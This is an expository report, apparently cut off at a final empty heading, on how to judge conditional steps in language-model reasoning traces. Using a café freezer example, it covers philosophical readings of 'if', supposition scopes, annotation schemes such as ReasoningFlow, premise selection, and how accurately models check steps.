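# Evaluating conditional steps in chains of reasoning written by language models

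## What a conditional step claims and when it counts as supported

A language model such as ChatGPT or Claude often writes out its reasoning before or alongside its answer, in text called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) calls this externalized reasoning, meaning that an observer can inspect and check intermediate steps that would otherwise stay hidden in the model's internal states. People read traces to find where a model went wrong or to decide how far to trust its answer, and developers use scores for individual steps to train new models. A correct answer is poor evidence that the steps before it are sound. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) cites results from the ProcessBench benchmark, where the rate of invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8% on a set of olympiad-level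 mathematics problems.

Much of a typical trace consists of conditional steps. A conditional step asserts or relies on "if A, then B", where A is the antecedent and B is the consequent. The word "if" need not appear. A step's premise set consists of the statements in the question and the earlier steps that it relies on. A conditional step counts as supported when its antecedent, together with the available premises, establishes the consequent or makes it sufficiently likely.

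Suppose a café owner opens the freezer one morning, finds soft ice cream, and asks a model whether there was a long power cut in the night. The model answers yes, after this trace:

1. If the power was out for six hours, the ice cream would soften.
2. The ice cream is soft, so the power was out.
3. If the freezer is serviced yearly, the café opened on time today.
4. The cause was a power cut or an open door, so take each in turn.
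5. Throw the ice cream away.

Most readers won't object to step (1). Step (2) has no "if" in it, but its "so" relies on a conditional: if the ice cream is soft, the power was out. That is the converse of step (1), and treating it as if it followed from step (1) is what logicians call the converse error. Step (3) is a missing-link conditional, one whose antecedent has no bearing on its consequent, though the consequent may well be true. Step (4) looks careful but omits the possibility of a faulty thermostat. Step (5) is an instruction that rests on an unstated rule about what to do with softened ice cream.

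These complaints have little value until it is clear what "if A, then B" claims. Philosophers have argued about that since antiquity without settling it, and we would judge this trace differently depending on which of their answers we accept.

### Three readings of "if"

Logic textbooks teach the material conditional, on which "if A, then B" is false when A is true and B is false, and true otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* traces the idea to Philo of Megara and its modern form to Frege, Whitehead and Russell. A good argument for this reading uses an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001). Two balls are in a bag, and all we know is that at least one of them is red. We can conclude that if the first is not red, the second is, without knowing of any connection between the balls. The material reading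 also causes few problems in mathematics, which is what many traces consist of.

Outside mathematics, this reading quickly gives wrong results, because it makes a conditional true whenever its antecedent is false or its consequent is true. Step (3) therefore counts as true if the café opened on time or if nobody services the freezer yearly.

The material reading can make both a conditional and its opposite nearly certain. Suppose the probability of a long power cut on a given night is P(power cut) = 0.05, and ice cream softens in nine out of ten such cuts, so P(soft | power cut) = 0.9. Here P(B|A), the conditional probability, is how likely B is on the supposition that A holds. Over 1,000 nights, that makes 50 with a cut, of which 45 end with soft ice cream and 5 with frozen. Any café owner would reject the claim "if the power was cut, the ice cream stayed frozen". Yet on the material reading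 it is false only on the 45 nights that had both a cut and soft ice cream, so its probability is 1 − 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.955. The sensible opposite, "if the power was cut, the ice cream softened", is false on 5 nights, so its probability is 0.995.

The material reading gives a conditional the probability 1 − P(A) × (1 − P(B|A)), which is always at least 1 − P(A). If a long power cut has probability 0.05, every conditional that supposes one scores at least 0.95, even "If there was a long power cut, the ice cream turned to gold." A checker who scored steps this way would accept almost any step that began from an unlikely supposition. Such steps are common in traces because diagnosis often involves supposing an unlikely cause and asking what would follow.

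The usual remedy comes from a footnote. Ramsey, in *General Propositions and Causality*, a manuscript of 1929, considered two people who argue about "if p, will q?" while in doubt about p. He described them as "adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and arguing about q on that basis. This is the Ramsey test: suppose A, keep the rest of what you believe as far as it fits, and judge B. Ramsey added that the two people are fixing their degrees of belief in q given p. The philosopher Ernest Adams later built a theory on that remark, and its central thesis is that a conditional is exactly as credible as the conditional probability:

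P(if A, then B) = P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A), provided P(A) is above zero.

For the café, this means counting only the 50 nights with a power cut and ignoring the other 950. The ice cream stayed frozen on 5 of those 50, so "if the power was cut, the ice cream stayed frozen" gets a probability of 0.1, compared with 0.955 under the material reading. The opposite claim, "if the power was cut, the ice cream did not stay frozen", gets 0.9. The two probabilities now sum to 1, as they should, so one can rise only if the other falls.

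The thesis has a limit. *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II* (Lewis, 1986) restates and extends Lewis's proof from ten years earlier that, except in trivial cases, "if A, then B" cannot be given a fixed meaning as a proposition that makes its probability equal P(B|A) under every assignment of probabilities. A score of 0.9 for a conditional step therefore measures how probable B is on the supposition of A, and a checker should not treat it as the chance that some further statement is true.

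The difference between the two readings also matters for step (4). On the material reading, "a power cut or an open door" is equivalent to "if it wasn't a power cut, it was the door". On the other reading, the first can be likely when the second is not, so a reader who infers the second from the first can go wrong. Suppose someone who accepted step (2) is now 0.9 sure of a power cut, gives 0.05 each to the door and the thermostat, and rules out two causes at once. The either-or statement gets 0.95, almost all of it from the power cut. If the power cut is ruled out, the door is only as likely as the thermostat, so the conditional gets 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with weather: rain tomorrow may be very likely, and "rain or snow" likelier still, without its being at all likely that if it doesn't rain it will snow.

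Step (3) still passes the Ramsey test. Suppose the café opens on time on 98 mornings in 100, whatever happens to the freezer. Then P(opened on time | serviced yearly) is 0.98, and step (3) scores higher than step (1).

Inferentialists think this verdict mistakes what "if" means. On their view, a conditional holds when its consequent can be inferred from its antecedent, so A has to be a reason for B. *Conditionals*, by Crupi and Iacona, traces the idea from the Stoics through the Middle Ages to Kant and Mill. One anonymous medieval treatise, the *Liber Consequentiarum*, equated every conditional with the argument formed by dropping "if" and putting "therefore" before the consequent. This rewording can be used to test a conditional. For example, "The power was out for six hours; therefore the ice cream softened" is a decent argument, but nobody would argue "The freezer is serviced yearly; therefore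 the café opened on time today."

Crupi and Iacona illustrate this with a football example. "If Real Madrid loses the first 10 matches, its coach will be fired" is a reasonable thing to say. If the consequent is replaced with "there will be at least 5 heads in the first 1,000 tosses" of a fair coin, the conditional sounds odd, even though the new consequent is much more likely to be true and the conditional probability is very high.

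The view comes in several versions. *Inferentialism* (2023), a manifesto for one of them, requires a compelling argument from the antecedent and the background premises to the consequent, with the antecedent pivotal in it. That fits reasoning traces well, because it allows for unstated premises but still requires A to contribute to the argument. Igor Douven's version is easier to calculate. He requires P(B|A) to exceed a threshold of at least one half and also to exceed P(B), the probability of the consequent without the supposition. Step (3) fails the second condition, since both probabilities are 0.98. Step (1) passes both, provided that soft ice cream is rare on ordinary mornings. The probabilities have to be those from before the owner looked into the freezer, because once the softness is known for certain, nothing can raise its probability, and a good explanation of it would fail the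 test.

The table compares the readings. The figure for the material reading of step (3) is based on an assumed probability of 0.8 that the freezer gets its yearly service.

| Conditional | Probability on the material reading | P(B\|A) | Is A a reason for B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the power was cut, the ice cream softened | 0.995 | 0.9 | Yes |
| If the power was cut, the ice cream stayed frozen | 0.955 | 0.1 | No |
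| If the freezer is serviced yearly, the café opened on time today | 0.984 | 0.98 | No |

Inferentialism has problems too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even modus ponens (inferring B from "if A, then B" and A) fails under Douven's conditions. With a threshold of 0.85, A and the conditional are each acceptable at a probability of 0.9, but together they guarantee B a probability of only 0.81, which is below the threshold. Anyone who grades a trace one step at a time against a fixed threshold will have the same problem.

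A rival explanation of why missing-link conditionals sound wrong is that they are credible but misleading to say. If all the players have flu, the match is off whatever the weather. A speaker who then says "if it rains, the match will be cancelled" believes it but wrongly suggests that the rain matters. Experiments give the inferentialists some support, since they have found that the probability people assign to a conditional tracks P(B|A) only when A raises the chance of B. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) found that conditional probability and relevance both influence language models' judgements too, though unevenly.

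For checking traces, it makes little difference whether step (3) is false or only misleading. Either way, its antecedent contributes nothing to its consequent, and a check that lets it pass has missed a defect. The definition of support therefore takes the degree of support from the Ramsey test, and takes from inferentialism the requirement that the antecedent contribute to that support.

### What is the case and what would have been

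The conditionals so far have been indicative, with antecedents that are open possibilities. The owner, for example, does not know whether the power failed. Traces also contain counterfactual conditionals, such as "if the power had stayed on, the ice cream would have stayed frozen", which need different handling.

The standard illustration is a pair of sentences about the Kennedy assassination. Most people accept "if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", because somebody killed him. Few accept "if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". In the café example, the ice cream is soft, so we can safely say that if the power wasn't cut, something else softened it. But to say that if the power hadn't been cut, something else would have softened it is to claim that there was a second fault that would have softened it anyway. The philosophical literature credits the observation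 to Adams, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals* points out that his 1970 sentences were about whether Kennedy would be alive today, and that he was careful to call one justified and the other not, rather than one true and the other false.

The name "counterfactual" and the grammar of a conditional can both mislead. A counterfactual can have a true antecedent, and can even be evidence for it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a doctor says that if Jones had taken arsenic, he would have shown exactly the symptoms he is showing now, which is evidence that he took it. Step (1) contains "would", but its antecedent is something the owner is still trying to find out, so a checker can treat the step as indicative.

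The arithmetic does change if the electricity company confirms that the supply never failed. P(power cut) is then zero, so the formula for P(B|A) divides by zero and the probabilistic form of the Ramsey test gives no answer. Ramsey saw this problem and added in his footnote that, for someone certain that p is false, the question keeps a meaning only as one about what follows from certain laws or hypotheses. Sisti argues in *Ramsey's Lost Counterfactual* that later writers overlooked a full account of counterfactuals behind that remark. In her reconstruction, a counterfactual is an instance of a general law, applied to the antecedent together with unstated facts that the speaker takes for granted.

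Those unstated facts can reverse the verdict on a counterfactual step. Ramsey's example was whether he would have gone for a walk if there had been no meeting. He would have if we hold fixed that the secretary is careful, but not if we hold fixed that he had received a notice of a meeting. In the café example, "if the power had stayed on, the ice cream would have stayed frozen" is true if the thermostat was working and the door was closed, but false if the thermostat was broken. A checker therefore has to decide which facts stay fixed before grading a counterfactual step, and the trace often won't include them.

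### Four questions about one step

A conditional step can go wrong in more than one way, and a single score for "good reasoning" doesn't show which. It helps to ask four questions separately.

A conditional step "if A, then B" raises four questions. The first is whether B follows. Step (2) fails this test because the premises don't rule out the door or the thermostat. The second is whether A matters to B. Step (3) fails this test, however likely its consequent is. The third is whether the rule behind the step is acceptable. Argumentation theorists call such a rule a warrant, the general and often unstated principle that is meant to license the move from antecedent to consequent. Step (5) relies on something like "if ice cream has softened, throw it away". The instruction follows from that rule, but the rule itself is questionable because it would also require throwing away a tub that spent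 ten minutes on the counter. The fourth is whether the model's answer depended on the step. Without step (3), the model would presumably have blamed the power cut anyway.

Existing schemes for grading traces use different categories. Lee and Hockenmaier sort them under four criteria: groundedness (the step agrees with the facts in the query), validity (it contains no errors), coherence (earlier steps supply what it presupposes) and utility (it helps to reach the correct answer). Validity is the closest to whether B follows. But in some of the work they survey, a step counts as valid if it doesn't contradict the steps before it, so the remark about the freezer service would be valid.

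The question about the model's answer differs from the other three because it concerns the model rather than the argument. It is usually called a question of faithfulness, a word with two meanings in the literature. According to Lee and Hockenmaier, the word more often refers to logical consistency between a text and the query or earlier steps, which is close to what support means. It can also refer to whether a trace accurately represents the process inside the model that produced the answer, and this report uses it only in that sense from here on.

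Support and faithfulness can each occur without the other. Nwadike and colleagues observe that a trace may reflect what the model relied on and still be incorrect. Step (2) could be an example, if the model really did infer a power cut directly from the softness. The opposite case, a supported step that the model did not rely on, is harder to spot. The owner's question mentioned a power cut, and the model may have answered yes for that reason alone, without using step (1). *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from prompt to answer. In faithful reasoning the prompt influences the answer through the trace, while in unfaithful reasoning it bypasses the trace, which may still look entirely plausible.

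Nwadike and colleagues propose changing a step that should affect the solution and checking whether the answer changes. For example, a tester could rewrite step (2) as "the ice cream is soft, so the door was open". If the model's answer is still a power cut, the step is weak evidence of how the model reached that answer.

A reader who has the premises can judge whether a step is supported, but finding out whether the answer depended on that step generally requires running the model again. Reading the step more closely is a poor substitute. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had models finish their traces many times from just before a given step and many times from just after it, and counted how often they reached their original answer. In one trace on a competition geometry problem, the model questioned twice whether it had made a mistake, in two steps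 that look equally important on the page. The first time, it suspected the problem setup, and the chance of reaching its final answer did not change. The second time, it suspected the coordinates of a single point and found a sign error there, and the chance rose from about 52% to about 94%.

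## Finding the conditional steps and the premises they rest on

Reasoning traces can be very long. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) divided traces into units of a sentence or less, and those that the open model QwQ-32B wrote for competition mathematics problems averaged 456 units. An evaluator has to find a conditional step and identify what it rests on before judging whether it is supported. The procedure is to split the trace into units, mark the explicit conditionals and then the implicit ones, mark where each supposition begins and ends, and attach a premise set to each step.

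### Splitting the trace and marking the conditionals

A sentence is often too large a unit. Step (2) of the café trace, "The ice cream is soft, so the power was out", combines something the owner reported with something the model inferred, and only the second part can be a bad inference. Lee and colleagues instruct a language model to split a sentence where its parts have different roles. One rule separates an assumption from its consequence, so "Assuming a = 1," becomes one unit and the claim about what follows becomes another. Another rule keeps a sentence whole when the premise comes after the conclusion, presumably because their scheme allows links only from earlier units to later ones.

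The rule about assumptions can mislead a reader checking conditionals. If we split "If the power was out for six hours, the ice cream would soften" at the comma, the second unit looks like an unconditional prediction. Recording a conditional as one item with two parts is safer, wherever the text is split.

Automatic splitting also goes wrong in cruder ways. When Lee and colleagues asked models to split a whole trace in one go, some units did not match the original text and others ran past 10,000 characters, so they now split the trace into paragraphs by a fixed rule first. In 95.6% of the remaining mismatches between people and the model, one side had split a sentence into more pieces than the other, and the model did this nearly twice as often as people did. In the examples they looked at, the overall structure of the trace survived. Extra cuts matter more for our purposes because they can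 separate an antecedent from its consequent.

Explicit conditionals are easy to search for, but "if", "only if" and "unless" need careful reading. "Check if the door was shut" contains no conditional, because "if" there means "whether". "The ice cream softens only if the power fails" means that if the ice cream softened, the power failed, the reverse of what the word order suggests. "The ice cream stays frozen unless the power fails" means that if the power doesn't fail, the ice cream stays frozen.

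Implicit conditionals take more judgement to find. Words such as "suppose", "assume" and "case 1" introduce a supposition. "Then", "in that case" and "otherwise" usually refer back to one, and "so", "since" and "therefore" connect a premise to a conclusion. Searching for these words will miss some conditionals and produce false hits. For example, the "so" in step (4) introduces a plan, and step (5) has no marker at all. A candidate can be tested by writing it out as "if A, then B" and asking whether someone who denied it would still have a reason to accept the step. Step (5) relies on "if ice cream has softened, then it should be thrown away", because anyone who denied that would have no reason to accept the step.

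Applied to the café trace, the procedure gives this:

| Step | Conditional to check | Premises available | Premises left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the power was out for six hours, the ice cream would soften | None | How long a freezer stays cold without power |
| 2 | If the ice cream is soft, the power was out | The owner's report; step (1) | Nothing else softened it |
| 3 | If the freezer is serviced yearly, the café opened on time today | None | Any connection between the two |
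| 4 | If it wasn't a power cut, it was an open door | The owner's report | There is no third cause |
| 5 | If the ice cream is soft, throw it away | The owner's report | A rule about softened ice cream |

Step (1) is listed as a premise of step (2) because the model seems to have relied on it, even though it does not justify the inference. A checker without step (1) could still reject step (2), but would not see that the model had reversed a conditional.

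### Where a supposition begins and ends

Step (4) announces two cases, but the trace never works through them. Imagine that the owner had mentioned a dry floor in front of the freezer, and that the model had continued like this:

- (a) Suppose the door was open all night.
- (b) Then frost would have melted, and the floor would be wet.
- (c) The floor is dry, so the door was not open all night.
- (d) Suppose instead that the power was cut.
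- (e) In that case the oven clock would be flashing.
- (f) The floor is wet, so mop it before customers arrive.

Line (b) is good reasoning even though the floor is not actually wet, because it only claims what would follow if the door were open. In line (f), the model treats the wet floor as a fact after dropping the supposition that the door is open. A checker who compares each line with the facts would object to both lines. A checker who ignores suppositions and only looks for agreement with some earlier line could accept both.

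Mathematicians use false suppositions deliberately in proof by contradiction. The annotation guide for ReasoningFlow has an example about square numbers. Suppose that some integer m satisfies m² = 4n + 3 for an integer n. Then m² is odd, so m is odd and we can write m = 2k + 1. That gives m² = 4(k² + k) + 1, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, but the supposition requires a remainder of 3. This contradiction shows that the supposition is false for every integer m.

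A supposition's scope is the stretch of text in which it is in force. *Generative Logic* (2025), which describes an automated theorem prover, gives a rule for scopes: reasoning inside a scope may use statements from outside it, but nothing derived inside may be used outside. If the prover assumes A and derives B, it passes "A implies B" to the outer level and deletes everything else in the scope. Lines (a) and (b) should therefore leave the conditional "if the door was open all night, the floor would be wet", which is the one to check. Line (c) then uses that conditional and the dry floor to conclude, validly, that the door was not open all night.

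Reasoning by cases closes the scopes of its suppositions in a similar way. If either a power cut or an open door softened the ice cream, and each supposition separately leads to the advice to throw it away, the model may give that advice without deciding which one happened. The argument still depends on the list of cases being complete, and the café model's list omits the thermostat as a possible cause.

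Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) built scopes into software that converts traces about grid puzzles into graphs of claims. Each new hypothetical assumption opens a numbered branch, and a language model assigns every claim to a branch or to the main line. Only one type of inference, called a discharge, may lead from a branch back to the main line. If the trace explicitly presents a branch as ending in a contradiction, the software does not count the claim that started the branch as an error. They apply this exemption sparingly because it depends on the software identifying the branch's boundaries correctly. Their instructions also require the premises and conclusion of every inference except a discharge to share a scope. This requirement is stricter than the prover's rule and makes it hard to represent a branch that contradicts an established fact.

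The end of a supposition is usually harder to find than its beginning. A model may reject the supposition, as in line (c), or switch to another, as in line (d). It may also write "either way", or continue without marking the end. If the model went straight from line (e) to "so there was a power cut", it would have assumed its answer rather than derived it.

Some suppositions stay in force to the end of the chain. One example in the ReasoningFlow guide begins by assuming that methane's C–H stretching wavenumber is about 3,000 per centimetre. A model might well calculate an answer from this assumption and never return to it. The answer then holds only if the assumption does, so the assumption belongs in the premise set of every later step that depends on it, including the last.

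A checker also has to choose which outside statements to keep as premises inside a scope. Say the model wrote "suppose the power stayed on" after concluding in step (2) that the power was out. Those two statements contradict each other, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a strict logical checker that kept both would approve any consequent. Ramsey advised keeping other beliefs only as far as they fit the supposition, which here means setting aside the conclusion of step (2). In a proof by contradiction, however, the conflicting facts have to stay, because the proof consists of finding the conflict. The checker therefore has to decide what a supposition is for before choosing the premises.

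### The ReasoningFlow scheme

ReasoningFlow is a detailed scheme for marking up traces in this way. It turns a trace into a graph whose nodes are units of text and whose edges are the relations between them. Edges always run from earlier text to later text. Eight labels cover what the model writes, and a ninth, Context, covers what the user supplied. The examples below come from the café trace, except for a few that are invented where the trace has none.

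| Node label | Meaning | Café example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Text from the user | "Was there a long power cut?" |
| Planning | What to do next | "so take each in turn" |
| Fact | Outside knowledge | "Freezers usually run at about −18 °C" |
| Reasoning | An inference from earlier units | "so the power was out" |
| Restatement | A repetition of earlier text | "The ice cream is soft" |
| Assumption | A premise marked as not necessarily true | "Suppose the door was open all night" |
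| Example | An instance of a general idea | "Take a small tub near the door" |
| Reflection | An opinion about earlier units | "That seems plausible" |
| Conclusion | An answer that the model asserts | "Yes, there was a long power cut" |

The Assumption label opens a scope. When units depend on an assumption, the guide tells annotators to judge their validity relative to that assumption. It also tells them not to label anything inside the assumption's scope as a Conclusion.

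There are 14 edge labels. Five show where a unit comes from: *infer*, *execute* (carrying out a plan), *restate*, *elaborate-fact* and *exemplify*. Four concern plans: *proceed*, *verify*, *decompose* and *backtrack*. Three link a unit to the model's evaluation of it: *positive*, *negative* and *uncertain*. The last two, *support* and *attack*, show whether two statements agree.

None of these labels means "conditional". Lee and colleagues use *infer* for relations that are separate in Rhetorical Structure Theory, an older scheme for annotating prose, including cause, explanation and condition. Separating these relations matters for conditionals, although Lee and colleagues argue that it would not change how later analyses treat them. Someone who writes "since the power was out, the ice cream softened" asserts that the power was out, but someone who writes "if the power was out, the ice cream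 softened" does not. Anyone using the scheme to check conditionals therefore needs an extra mark to show whether the antecedent is asserted in the trace.

People can apply the labels consistently. Four of the authors annotated 31 traces on mathematics, physics and chemistry questions, about 2,100 steps, with two people working separately on each trace. Their agreement was 0.885 on node labels and 0.919 on edges, using a coefficient that corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The test somewhat favoured agreement because the annotators had designed the scheme and all worked from units that one of them had already cut. The figures therefore don't show whether people agree on where a step begins and ends. In a typical disagreement, one annotator labelled a sentence that began "Given that Z is the midpoint, we can use the midpoint formula" as reasoning and another labelled it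 as a plan.

Language models then annotated 1,260 traces, about 247,700 steps, which five models had written on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and debate questions. Lee and colleagues tested the annotating models against the hand-made set using F1, a score that combines precision (the share of proposed labels that are right) with recall (the share of true labels found). The best score on nodes was 0.865, but the best on edges, from a different model, was 0.646. If the edge model's precision and recall were equal, about 35% of the links it proposed would be wrong, and it would miss about 35% of the real ones. Its agreement with human edge labels was 0.677, compared with 0.919 between two people on the same coefficient. After repeated software failures, the team used a cheaper model for 289 traces, and that model's edge score was 0.583.

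A person later corrected the automatic labels on 30 traces, and the corrected version matched the original with an F1 of 0.869 on edges. A reviewer will accept some labels they wouldn't have chosen themselves, and Lee and colleagues say agreement would probably be lower if someone annotated the traces from scratch. The whole exercise cost about $2,600, or roughly two dollars a trace.

Assumptions make up only 2.8% of the nodes. Lee and colleagues searched the graphs for two patterns that show how models use them. They found 161 assumptions that later steps argue against, which indicates a proof by contradiction, and 2,514 that lead to another assumption, which usually indicates a search through cases. Together the patterns cover 41.9% of Assumption nodes. These counts are approximate because they depend on the edge labels, the least accurate part of the annotation. They suggest that models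 use assumptions far more often to work through alternatives than to refute what they have assumed, and that checking whether the list of cases is complete deserves at least as much attention as checking how contradictions are handled.

More than half of the assumptions fit neither pattern. Some are presumably uncertain facts that the model adopted and never questioned again, like the methane figure. Lee and colleagues say there has been little work on evaluating hypothetical reasoning by how plausible the assumption is or how completely the model covers the cases, rather than by whether each statement is true.

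### Attaching a premise set

The usual definition of a premise set comes from *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta et al., 2025). A step's premises are a subset of the earlier text that is enough on its own for a checker to verify the step, but would not be enough if any one premise were removed. Verifying a step includes finding that it is wrong, so incorrect steps have premise sets too.

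The second condition doesn't always pick out a single set. If the owner reports soft ice cream and the model repeats it, either statement could serve as the premise. In such cases, ReasoningFlow links to the original and ignores the repetition. The definition also leaves out anything the trace never states, so Berdoz and colleagues insert a placeholder wherever an inference clearly needs a premise that isn't in the text. In the café trace, a placeholder would mark the missing rule behind step (5), so the checker would know to ask what the rule is.

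Mukherjee and colleagues tried two ways of finding premises. In the first, a language model reads everything up to a step and lists all its premises at once. In the second, the model decides separately whether each earlier step is a premise. On correct solutions to grade-school problems, GPT-4o found 94% of premises with the first method and 99% with the second, but its precision fell from 89% to 75% because the second method tended to include premises of premises. The second method also requires a separate judgment for each pair of steps, and a trace of 456 units contains over 100,000 pairs.

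Results for the first method depended on the size of the model and the difficulty of the problems:

| Model | Recall, grade-school | Precision, grade-school | Recall, competition | Precision, competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 86% | 90% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98% | 81% | 97% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64% | 67% | 60% | 56% |

All of these models date from 2024, so current ones would probably do better. The reference answers came from another model, OpenAI's o1-preview. Two authors checked 71 of its premise annotations and disagreed with four. The solutions were also shorter and more orderly than the traces that reasoning models write now.

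Chen, Sritharan and colleagues applied the first method to longer traces in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026). Their software treats each sentence as a step, discards sentences that make no checkable claim, and links the rest into what they call a premise tree. They cite the 90% recall that Mukherjee and colleagues reported, but did not test how accurate their own trees are. Such a filter might also discard the supposition in a conditional step. "Suppose the door was open" makes no checkable claim, but without it "the floor would be wet" has lost its premise.

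The only accuracy figures are for the whole system, which also looks up facts and tests the logic. On 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences, it found 80% of the errors, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. GPT-5 with a simple prompt found 66% of the errors, and 43% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. When the system wrongly marks an early step as false, it also flags the steps linked to it as dependent, and these inherited flags made up 44% of the false alarms. In one trace, a single misjudged statement about sums of consecutive integers led to a run of 18 flagged steps.

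### How much of the trace to show the checker

Mukherjee and colleagues found that models are too lenient when they check steps with the whole trace in view. They had models look for steps that contained a mistake of their own and for steps that were sound but relied on an earlier mistake. The table gives Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on incorrect solutions to grade-school problems, first with everything written so far and then with only the premises the model had picked out itself.

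| Type of step | Whole trace so far | Selected premises |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 97% | 89% |
| Contains its own error | 61% | 75% |
| Relies on an earlier error | 12% | 58% |

The two conditions differed in more than the amount of text. Given the whole trace, the model chose among all the labels in a single answer. Given selected premises, it answered separate questions about calculation and logic, and a program then followed the links to find steps that relied on earlier errors. That program probably accounts for much of the increase from 12% to 58%.

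Smaller models didn't always benefit. Llama 3.1 8B recognised 91% of the steps in correct solutions to competition problems as correct when it had the whole trace, but only 51% when it had selected premises, and its overall accuracy on those problems fell from 60% to 55%. Part of the reason may be that its precision in selecting premises for these problems was only 51%.

Mukherjee and colleagues argue that a missing premise does more damage than an extra one. If the café owner had said that the thermostat was working and the door had stayed shut, step (2) would be a reasonable inference, but a checker who hadn't seen those remarks would reject it. Missing premises are also common. When Berdoz and colleagues examined 200 inferences that their software had extracted, 75.5% were completely right, and most of the others lacked a premise. Extra premises can do harm too. If the owner mentioned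 that the café opened on time, adding that remark to the premises of step (3) would guarantee its consequent and hide that the antecedent contributes nothing.

Lee and colleagues had a model judge each step in their graphs using an intermediate amount of context, the units directly linked to the step and those one link further back. They reviewed 153 of the errors the model flagged and judged 61% to be clear errors and another 19% to be partial errors.

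A checker can sensibly start by judging a conditional step against the premise set and every supposition in force, and look at more of the trace only if the step fails. Looking further can correct the verdict on a step that failed because a premise was missing. It won't catch a step that passed because the set contained too much, so the checker should first remove any premise that merely states the consequent.

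## Checking whether the consequent follows from the premises

To find out whether the consequent of a conditional step follows, it helps to add the antecedent to the premises. For step (1), the checker supposes that the power was out for six hours, adds whatever the trace has already established, and determines whether the ice cream would soften.

A conclusion can follow from premises in a strict sense or a looser one. In the strict sense, premises entail a conclusion when no possible situation makes the premises true and the conclusion false. Programs called solvers test this by adding the denial of the conclusion to the premises and searching for a situation in which all of these statements are true. If there is none, the conclusion follows. In the looser sense, which is usual in research on language, premises entail a conclusion if a person using common sense would accept it given the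 premises. Step (1) passes the looser test but fails the strict one, because its premise set doesn't include how long a freezer stays cold. Language models can apply the looser test, and most checking systems use some combination of language models and solvers.

### How an inference goes wrong

Combining step (1) with one further fact gives four possible arguments, each of which has a name in logic. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) bases its test of language models on these four. The probabilities in the table use the earlier figures for the café, a power cut on 5% of nights and soft ice cream after 90% of cuts. We also assume that ice cream softens on 10% of nights without a cut.

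| Further fact | Conclusion | Name | Valid? | Probability of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The power was out | The ice cream softened | Modus ponens | Yes | 0.90 |
| The ice cream stayed frozen | The power was not out | Modus tollens | Yes | 0.99 |
| The ice cream softened | The power was out | Affirming the consequent | No | 0.32 |
| The power was not out | The ice cream stayed frozen | Denying the antecedent | No | 0.90 |

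Step (2) affirms the consequent, which amounts to reversing the conditional. Of the 1,000 nights in the earlier example, 45 have both a power cut and soft ice cream. Of the 950 nights without a cut, 95 also have soft ice cream. The probability of a cut given soft ice cream is therefore 45/140, or about 0.32. This is higher than the original 0.05, so soft ice cream is evidence of a cut, but another cause is still about twice as likely. If ice cream softened on only one in 1,000 nights without a cut, the probability of a cut given soft ice cream would be 0.98.

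This argument denies the antecedent, so it is invalid, yet its conclusion has a probability of 0.9. That probability comes entirely from the assumption that ice cream rarely softens while the power is on, not from step (1). A checker needs to examine both the form and the conclusion to avoid rejecting a likely conclusion or missing that the stated reason is irrelevant. The best verdict is therefore that the argument lacks a premise.

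Step (4) leaves out a case, the thermostat, and step (5) relies on unstated knowledge, the rule about softened ice cream. Unstated knowledge is often harmless, like the fact about freezers that step (1) relies on. It does more harm when it overrides information given in the question. If the owner had said that the freezer has a backup battery, the usual fact about freezers would no longer support step (1).

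In *Learning to Reason via Mixture-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that reversed conditionals and omitted cases made up nearly 66% of a small model's errors on FOLIO, a set of logic problems. The other errors were misquoting a fact and using commonsense knowledge that the problem did not allow. When the researchers read the traces themselves, they saw the model go from "if A, then B" to "if not A, then not B", which is logically equivalent to reversing the conditional.

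### How well models recognise these patterns

A model can only judge an inference if it can tell valid patterns from invalid ones. Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave 29 models 20 examples of each pattern and asked for a yes or no. In one example, the premises were that Sue was at a wedding if Mary was, and that Sue was not there. The models had to say whether it follows that Mary was not there. A second set used invented words, such as "the flugel was blimmed", so that knowledge of the world could not help.

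Llama 3.1 405B scored highest, at 89.5%, on the patterns whose status is uncontroversial, which included some with "might" and "must". One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 54.3%, where guessing gives 50%. Reasoning in writing first helped the models a good deal, raising GPT-4o from 79.7% to 88.7%. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do with a short, tidy example.

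Later work has also found that models are sensitive to wording. Holliday and colleagues got much the same answers whether they asked what we can "infer", "deduce" or "conclude". But when they asked whether the form of argument was logically valid, some models accepted fewer fallacies and also fewer valid inferences. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested inferences with the word "probably" and found that yes-or-no judgements shifted when only the format of the question changed. Anyone using a model as a judge should therefore try more than one wording before trusting a close verdict.

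Steps in real reasoning traces are harder to check than textbook patterns. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Kohli, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model, accepted 97.2% of the correct steps in solutions to olympiad mathematics problems but caught only 45.6% of the incorrect ones. Kohli, Zhou and colleagues argue that a model judging steps directly can reward text for being fluent and familiar, and they propose giving it a narrower task.

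### Asking a model to label the link

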